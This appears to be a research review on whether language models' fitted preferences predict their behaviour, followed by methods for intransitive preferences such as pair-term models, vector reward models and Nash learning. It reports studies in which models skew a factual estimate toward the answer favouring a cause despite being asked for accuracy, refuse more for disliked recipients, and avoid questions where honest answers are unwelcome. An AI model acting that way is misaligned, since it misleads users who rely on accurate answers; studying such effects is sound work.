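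Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested whether the advice that five models from two companies give users matches the models' own preferences. Each model compared every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, the scores used in chess. In separate conversations, they asked each model which of two recipients a user should donate to. The ratings from the two questions had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, the amounts had correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 with the models' preferences.

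The two questions are similar, and the second described the decision as subjective, which may have led the model to use its own preferences. Refusals are better evidence because the models were not asked to express preferences by refusing. All five models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they had ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. However, the same safety training could cause both low rankings and more refusals for controversial recipients.

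### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a model prefers an outcome, it should work harder when good work can bring that outcome about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes a large test of this idea on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers first refitted utilities for each model in four domains. Three covered saving different numbers of people or animals, grouped by religion, nationality or species, and the fourth covered political policies.

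The 28 fits mentioned earlier, which predicted held-out choices well, each used between 3,542 and 13,572 forced choices. The researchers showed every sampled pair in both orders and counted any answer they could not parse as half a vote for each option.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in this outcome. One came from the top third of the model's ranking, and the other from the bottom third of the same domain. Three other language models judged which text was better, without seeing the outcomes.

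The judges called a tie in 54% of the 8,400 pairs. In the rest, they chose the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time. The table compares this with the effects of other changes to the prompt, again leaving out ties.

| First text compared with second text | First text wins | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, compared with a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
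| Preferred outcome, compared with a standard one (funding for a children's hospital) | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Urged to make a maximum effort, compared with no urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class", compared with "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, compared with no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Urging the model to try harder raised a text's score by 1.20 on the Bradley-Terry scale, while offering a preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one raised it by 0.05. The choice of outcome also had no effect when models reasoned before writing their essays. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, models solved 57.7% when offered preferred outcomes, 59.5% when offered dispreferred ones and 57.3% with no incentive.

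Slama and colleagues also found little effect on performance when they told models that correct answers would earn donations for a particular recipient. On yes-or-no reading questions, two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship. The differences were tiny, with one of the first two models improving only from 88.9% to 89.5%.

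They found no significant effect on longer tasks that required tools, but these tests were too small to detect an effect of that size. On hacking challenges, each model made 400 attempts for its favourite recipients and 400 for its least favourite. If a model succeeded 80% of the time, a difference of less than about 5 percentage points would not have been significant.

### Possible reasons for the gap

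The incentive study had enough data to rule out a large average effect. Even the top of its confidence interval, 53.6%, is well below the 61.2% that came from replacing "skilled" with "world-class". The evidence on individual models is weaker. The researchers report that no model reliably did better work for preferred outcomes on any of the four tasks. But each combination of model and task had only about 138 comparisons without a tie, and a text had to win about 64% of them to pass the correction for multiple tests. The test could therefore have missed an incentive effect on one model as large as the typical effect of "world-class".

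Urging the models to try harder improved their texts on the writing tasks, so they had not already been working at full effort. This also answers the objection that a model acting on its utilities might work equally hard for good and very good outcomes if it had no reason to save effort. Such a model would already have been doing its best to fund a children's hospital, and urging would have made no difference. On standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, however, even urging did not raise scores, so the LiveCodeBench result provides little evidence about motivation.

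The models may not have believed that a sponsor would fund anything. This is less likely because harmful outcomes, presented in the same kind of prompt, led to worse texts even after the researchers removed refusals. The models must have taken the outcomes into account, though they may have reacted to alarming words without believing the story.

The harmful outcomes also suggest that dislikes can affect a model's work even if likes do not. The researchers chose these outcomes, without fitting utilities to them, because developers had probably trained models to avoid them. But the main experiment showed a hint of the same pattern. In the 10% of pairs with the widest utility gaps, the text for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time, which the researchers attribute to models doing worse work for policies they disliked. Across all pairs, wider gaps did not reliably produce higher win rates.

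Two other explanations remain. The researchers favour the explanation that the forced choices do not reveal desires, so the utilities describe only how a model answers such questions. Slama and colleagues suggest that models might have real preferences that are weak compared with their training to help every user. If so, preferences should affect behaviour more when being helpful does not settle what to do.

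### Picking, persisting and exploring

Some experiments do find that preferences affect action in such situations. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a user asked the model to pick one of two activities at random. GPT-5.5 tended to pick the activities it had rated higher, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it.

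The researchers then gave the model a tool that returned the exact time, which it could have used to choose at random. The correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often looked at the time before deciding which option that time corresponded to. With a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation fell to 0.14. Two Claude models showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting. The ratings may partly reflect what the models thought was good for the user, since they were very similar to the models' ratings of how much each activity would benefit users.

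A model's estimates can also shift with what the user says depends on them. Betley and colleagues asked models how many spots all living giraffes have, and added that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. Most models' estimates on such questions shifted towards the answer that helped the good cause, although the prompt asked for accuracy. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 started with 54 million spots and revised its estimate down to 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million. The researchers inferred the models' values from these shifts and did not measure the values separately, so the experiment does not test whether fitted utilities predict what models do.

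A third experiment comes closer to measuring effort. Betley and colleagues told models to send money to various recipients, using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. Models tried more times for recipients they had rated higher, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers call this experiment exploratory, and with only about 16 recipients, a correlation of 0.42 could easily arise by chance, though Claude's 0.62 is less likely to. The experiment may have found an effect where the writing test did not because persistence is easier to vary than quality, or because these models were more advanced than those in the incentive study.

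Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let models explore a virtual building. They first asked each model what it would like to talk about, then filled one room with letters on its favourite topics. The other three rooms contained coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. Claude Opus 4 read an average of 4.6 letters in its favourite room and about two in each of the others. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a stronger preference, reading 9.8 letters in its favourite room and two or three in each of the others. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 read 26% of its letters in its favourite room, close to the 25% expected by chance.

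The researchers also attached prices and rewards to the rooms. Opus 4 still read more letters in its favourite room (6.0 against 4.0) when entering it cost 20 coins and entering the room with criticism cost two. When the favourite room paid two coins and the criticism room paid 20, Opus 4 read nearly as many letters in each (3.6 against 3.3), while Sonnet 4 switched to reading more in the criticism room (4.6 against 2.5). The coins had no other use and each condition had only ten sessions, so we cannot tell from these figures how strong the preferences were.

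The ratings and stated interests were simpler measures than fitted utilities. They show that models' answers can predict some of their actions, but not that utilities fitted to forced choices would predict them as well. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports strong and stable preferences in how models choose to spend their time. One was a preference for avoiding questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome, which developers seem unlikely to have trained on purpose.

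### Fitting utilities to decisions

Researchers can also use fitted utilities to predict decisions in a different setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers and uses them to predict decisions in the final rounds of games, where the models no longer had to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would get. Errors about its partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model.

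An alternative is to fit the utilities to decisions from the start. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked them to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They separately asked the models how likely the disease was. They then used a logistic model like Bradley-Terry to estimate the losses from a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral that best explained the decisions. For example, if the loss from a missed disease is four times that from a false alarm and deferring is not an option, a model that minimises expected loss should diagnose the disease whenever its probability exceeds 20%.

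Costs estimated in this way described the models' actions much better than the models' stated preferences did. Some advantage is to be expected, because the researchers fitted the costs to decisions of the same kind. All the models tested had trouble describing the costs that explained their own decisions, and trouble adopting different costs when prompted to.

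## Methods that do not force a single ranking

Bradley-Terry scores depend only on how often each option won, so they don't reflect which opponents it beat. Fitting a mixture of rankings or giving each option a distribution of utilities keeps more of that information. Other methods can represent cycles directly by adding a term for each pair of options or by describing each option with a vector. Nash learning trains a language model on pairwise preferences without turning them into scores.

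### A term for each pair

An intransitive Bradley-Terry model adds a pair term c to the difference between the scores:

log odds of A over B = a − b + c(A,B),

where c(B,A) = −c(A,B). Three options have two free scores and three pair terms, but only three choice probabilities to estimate them from. Any scores will fit if the pair terms make up the difference, so the analyst has to add a constraint.

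Spearing and colleagues set the pair terms to zero for every pair that includes one reference option. This makes the estimates unique, but the scores can be misleading because their order can depend on which option is the reference. Suppose rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each 90% of the time (a log odds of 2.2). With rock as the reference, paper scores 2.2, rock 0 and scissors −2.2, and the pair term for paper over scissors is −6.6. The predictions are right, and paper comes first. With scissors as the reference, the predictions would be the same, but rock would come first. Spearing and colleagues therefore report how far each pair's log odds are from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. In this example, that distance is 2.2 for all three pairs.

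Okahara and colleagues object that cycles also distort the ordinary fit. Their model without covariates requires each option's pair terms to sum to zero over all its opponents. This constraint makes the pair terms the cyclic component of the log odds and gives rock, paper and scissors equal scores.

With a hundred options, either constraint still leaves 4,851 free pair terms. Spearing and colleagues reduce this number by letting many pairs share the same value. Okahara and colleagues use a prior that pulls pair terms towards zero unless the data strongly support a larger value.

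Spearing and colleagues tested their model on nine seasons of American League baseball, fitting it to 70% of the games and predicting the rest. A coin-toss forecast loses 1 bit per game. Bradley-Terry reduced that loss by an average of 0.024 bits and the intransitive model by 0.068. Some of this gain may reflect temporary conditions rather than lasting cycles, because baseball teams play each other on several consecutive days and the random split put games from the same series in both the fitting and test data. If a team had injured players during a series, the model could learn this as a weakness against that opponent and use it to predict the held-out games from that series.

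Okahara and colleagues applied their model to 10,693 fights among ten canaries in 1936 and 1937. The cyclic component made up 43% of the squared size of the log odds, compared with 4.2% in the Chatbot Arena votes. Males usually beat females, but females tended to beat their own mates in the breeding season. When added to the model, sex and mating explained 82% of the score component and 34% of the cyclic component. Because the data pool fights from different seasons, some of the remaining cycles may reflect changes over time.

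In a smaller dataset of 503 encounters among nine guanacos, the model gave a 63% probability that the true majorities formed a ranking. An ordinary fit would have returned a ranking without showing this uncertainty. In simulations with strong cycles, the 95% intervals from a Bradley-Terry fit contained the true log odds 36% of the time, compared with 93% for the intransitive model. But the researchers generated the data from their own kind of model, so Bradley-Terry was bound to do badly.

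### A vector for each option

Pair terms cannot be estimated for pairs that nobody has compared, which rules them out for a reward model that has to score new responses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, instead train a network to give each response a vector. With two coordinates, x and y, the model is

log odds of A over B = x_A y_B − y_A x_B.

Swapping A and B only changes the sign, which makes the formula skew-symmetric. It is also bilinear, meaning linear in each vector separately. If every option has a y of 1, the formula reduces to x_A − x_B, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

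The following vectors reproduce the 90% cycle.

| Option | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1.59 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.80 | 1.38 |
| Paper | −0.80 | −1.38 |

The log odds of rock over scissors are 1.59 × 1.38 − 0 × (−0.80), or about 2.2, and the other two pairs give the same result. The three vectors are a third of a turn apart, and each option beats the next one anticlockwise. In the Bradley-Terry case, all the vectors end on the line y = 1, so they can't spread all the way around the origin, as a cycle requires.

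Longer vectors add more terms of the same form, and with enough coordinates the model can reproduce any set of log odds. The network processes each response once, so 100 responses take 100 passes. A network that processes two responses together can also represent cycles, but it would need a pass for each of the 4,950 pairs, and its output may depend on which response comes first.

Vector models are harder to fit than Bradley-Terry, whose log-likelihood is concave and so has a single peak. Makhijani and Ugander prove that the log-likelihood can't be concave in any model that allows cycles and calculates choice probabilities from the two options' own parameters. In a simplified version of the argument, let f(u, v) be the probability that an option with parameters u beats one with parameters v, and suppose that log f is concave. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A more than half the time,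 then f is above one half at (A,B), (B,C) and (C,A). By concavity, f is also above one half at the average of these three points. But that average compares the mean of the three options with itself, where f must equal exactly one half. Pair terms avoid this problem because they don't belong to either option.

In 1982, long before language models, Peter Fishburn proposed a skew-symmetric utility function φ(p, q) that compares two lotteries, with p preferred to q when φ is positive. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (2015) explains that expected utility is the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q). Fishburn's theory requires neither transitivity nor the independence axiom, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third one should not change which is better. Zhang and colleagues use the same form to predict how often people choose an option, whereas Fishburn's φ describes only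 which one they prefer.

Preferences of this kind may cycle, but there is always at least one lottery to which no other is preferred. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026) notes that this follows from von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. Nash learning relies on the same theorem.

### Nash learning

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that reads a prompt and two responses and estimates how likely a random person is to prefer the first. They then look for a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability, that no other policy beats on average:

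π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′).

P(π over π′) is the probability that a person prefers a response drawn from policy π to one drawn from policy π′. Every policy wins half the time against itself, so none can guarantee a win rate above one half. The minimax theorem shows that some policy wins at least half the time against any policy. When both sides use this policy, neither can gain by switching, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

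Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 90% of the time each, and a policy gives them with probabilities a, b and c. Against an opponent that always answers A, the policy wins with probability

0.5a + 0.1b + 0.9c = 0.5 + 0.4(c − b).

To avoid losing to an opponent that always answers A, the policy needs c to be at least b. By the same calculation, it needs a to be at least c against an opponent that always answers B, and b to be at least a against one that always answers C. All three conditions can hold only if a, b and c are equal, so the policy must give each answer a third of the time.

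A scalar reward model gives the three answers equal scores, so without a penalty for moving away from the reference model, every policy scores the same. This includes a policy that always answers A, even though it would lose 90% of the time to one that always answers C. In a simulation with a cycle of three colours, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found that a method based on the equilibrium returned each colour about a third of the time, while ordinary RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour.

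The mixture gives the options unequal probabilities when the preferences in the cycle differ in strength. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 70%, the equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Each option's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Bradley-Terry would put A first because A has the highest Borda score, although people prefer C to A 70% of the time.

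Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of human preferences. This is true when preferences form a cycle, but if one response beats every other more than half the time, the equilibrium without a penalty always chooses it. For example, if 60% of people prefer one of two answers, the other 40% never get the answer they prefer. The same property means Nash learning would choose A in Xing's example, correcting the fit, which scored B higher even though people chose A over B 60% of the time.

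Voting theorists call the same solution a maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Fishburn developed in 1984. The options are the candidates, and the winner is drawn from a lottery over them that no other lottery beats on average. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that without a penalty, RLHF picks the option with the highest Borda score, while Nash learning implements maximal lotteries.

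The two rules treat near-duplicates differently. In the earlier example, adding a second, nearly identical salad moved pie above curry in the fitted ranking. The maximal lottery would choose curry with or without the extra salad, because diners prefer curry to every other dish. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proves that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies two consistency conditions, one for near-duplicates and one for merging two groups of voters who would accept the same lottery.

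Finding the equilibrium for a language model is harder than solving a three-option example. A policy trained only against itself may keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back. Munos and colleagues train it against a blend of itself and the starting model, and penalise it for moving away from the starting model. They prove that the policy converges in a simplified setting where each response has its own adjustable probability. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also found that plain self-play may be unstable, and added a different stabilising step.

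### Where the measured gains come from

Zhang and colleagues first tested their vector model on cycles they had constructed by changing the criterion for the better response from pair to pair. The model predicted 100% of the choices, while Bradley-Terry, which fits a single ranking, predicted 50% to 63%. Any single ranking gets at least one of the three comparisons in a cycle wrong. The test shows that the vector model can learn cycles, but not that cycles occur in real preference data.

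On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the best vector model scored 82.3% and Bradley-Terry scored 74.9% when both used a network with 2 billion parameters. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. These gains are unlikely to come from handling cycles, because RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and a scalar reward could in principle get every such pair right. The vectors may have made the network easier to train.

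The researchers also used both kinds of reward model to train a language model and compared its answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on AlpacaEval. The table shows the results after the last of three rounds for two training methods, SPPO and GPO. The adjusted win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Reward model and training method | Win rate, Bradley-Terry | Win rate, vectors | Adjusted win rate, Bradley-Terry | Adjusted win rate, vectors | Extra length with vectors |
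|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% | 17% |
| 2 billion, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% | 20% |
| 8 billion, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% | 22% |
| 8 billion, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% | 65% |

The vector model raised the raw win rate in all four cases and lowered the adjusted win rate. Its advantage in the final round therefore seems to come from longer answers.

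The evidence for Nash learning is also thin. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had Google's PaLM 2 compare the summaries. Their best model beat the RLHF model 59.8% of the time, but it was one of 12 variants, and seven of the others lost to RLHF. The researchers say they did not aim to show that either approach was superior, partly because the comparison also depends on the quality of the preference and reward models.

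Nash learning could outperform RLHF even if preferences never cycled, because a policy with a higher average reward can still lose most comparisons. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, and one policy's answers always score 0, while another's score 10 a tenth of the time and −1 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average reward, 0.1, but wins only 34% of comparisons against the first. A developer who could choose any policy would pick one that always gives the highest-scoring answer, which maximizes both average reward and win rate, so the difference matters only when training or a penalty limits the choice of policy.

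Researchers could find out how much it helps to handle cycles by first measuring the cyclic share of the human data, then checking whether the gains are larger where that share is higher. The very small cyclic effect in the Chatbot Arena votes suggests there may be little to gain, at least in comparisons between whole models.

### Costs, and the case for a scalar reward

A vector is harder to inspect than a score. Rotating all the two-dimensional vectors by the same angle changes none of the predictions, so a single coordinate has no meaning by itself. Developers also can't sort responses by vector, as they can by reward, and read the top hundred to look for padding or flattery.

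Another drawback is that the answers are randomised. In the 90% cycle, two people who ask the same question will get different answers two times in three, and most people would prefer some other answer to the one they got. This may be acceptable for a choice of colour, but less so for medical advice.

A model that represents choices more faithfully also reproduces their biases more faithfully. If order bias produces a cycle, as in the earlier menu example, an intransitive model will treat the cycle as the customer's preference. Nash learning does not correct widely shared mistakes either. When most people overlook a flaw in an answer, that answer wins most of its comparisons. In the Pell Grant example, the equilibrium would always leave out the grant, however much it mattered to the poorer students.

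A developer may want a scalar reward even if preferences are not scalar. A fixed reward gives training a stable target, whereas in Nash learning the value of a response depends on what the opponent does. A scalar reward also commits the developer to one ranking that others can examine and criticise. If majority preferences truly form a cycle, any ranking will contradict at least one majority, but the developer may accept this for the sake of consistency.

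This argument is weaker when the majorities already form a ranking and the fitted scores contradict it, as in Xing's example. The target can also shift when developers collect new comparisons from an updated model because, as Munos and colleagues point out, a response's score depends on the other responses in the training data. The probability that people prefer one response to another does not depend on what else they compared.

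### What to report beside the scores

Analysts who keep ordinary scores can still report how much the scores leave out. For example, they can report the cyclic share of the log odds alongside the share that sampling noise alone would produce, estimated with simulations like Xing's for Chatbot Arena.

For example, the first two canteen customers had the same fitted worths, but the cyclic share is zero for the first and 67% for the second. With thirty choices per pair, noise alone would produce a share of about 5% on average.

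Okahara and colleagues suggest two further summaries. One sorts the options into blocks and ranks one block above another only when the data clearly support every comparison between their members. The other is a diagram of all the well-supported pairwise preferences, including any cycles. At the strictest setting, all ten canaries fell into a single block, but the diagram still showed a clear winner in many pairs.

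Analysts can also calculate several kinds of score from the same choices. Frauen and colleagues provide confidence intervals for Borda scores, least-squares scores and rank centrality. Rank centrality scores each option by the share of time an imagined judge would spend there while moving repeatedly between options, more often to those that tend to beat the current one. If these scores put two options in different orders, the data alone do not determine which should rank higher.

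Fitting the scores separately for each order, wording and answer format would show how much they depend on the frame. For Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets, for example, separate fits show a large gap between prices and choices that the pooled fit does not show.

Rates of neutral answers show where a forced choice may have created a preference. They are most useful when calculated separately for each pair, since the overall rate can be low even when nearly every answer on a few pairs is neutral. The analyst can then fit the scores twice, once counting each neutral answer as half a win for each side and once leaving neutral answers out.
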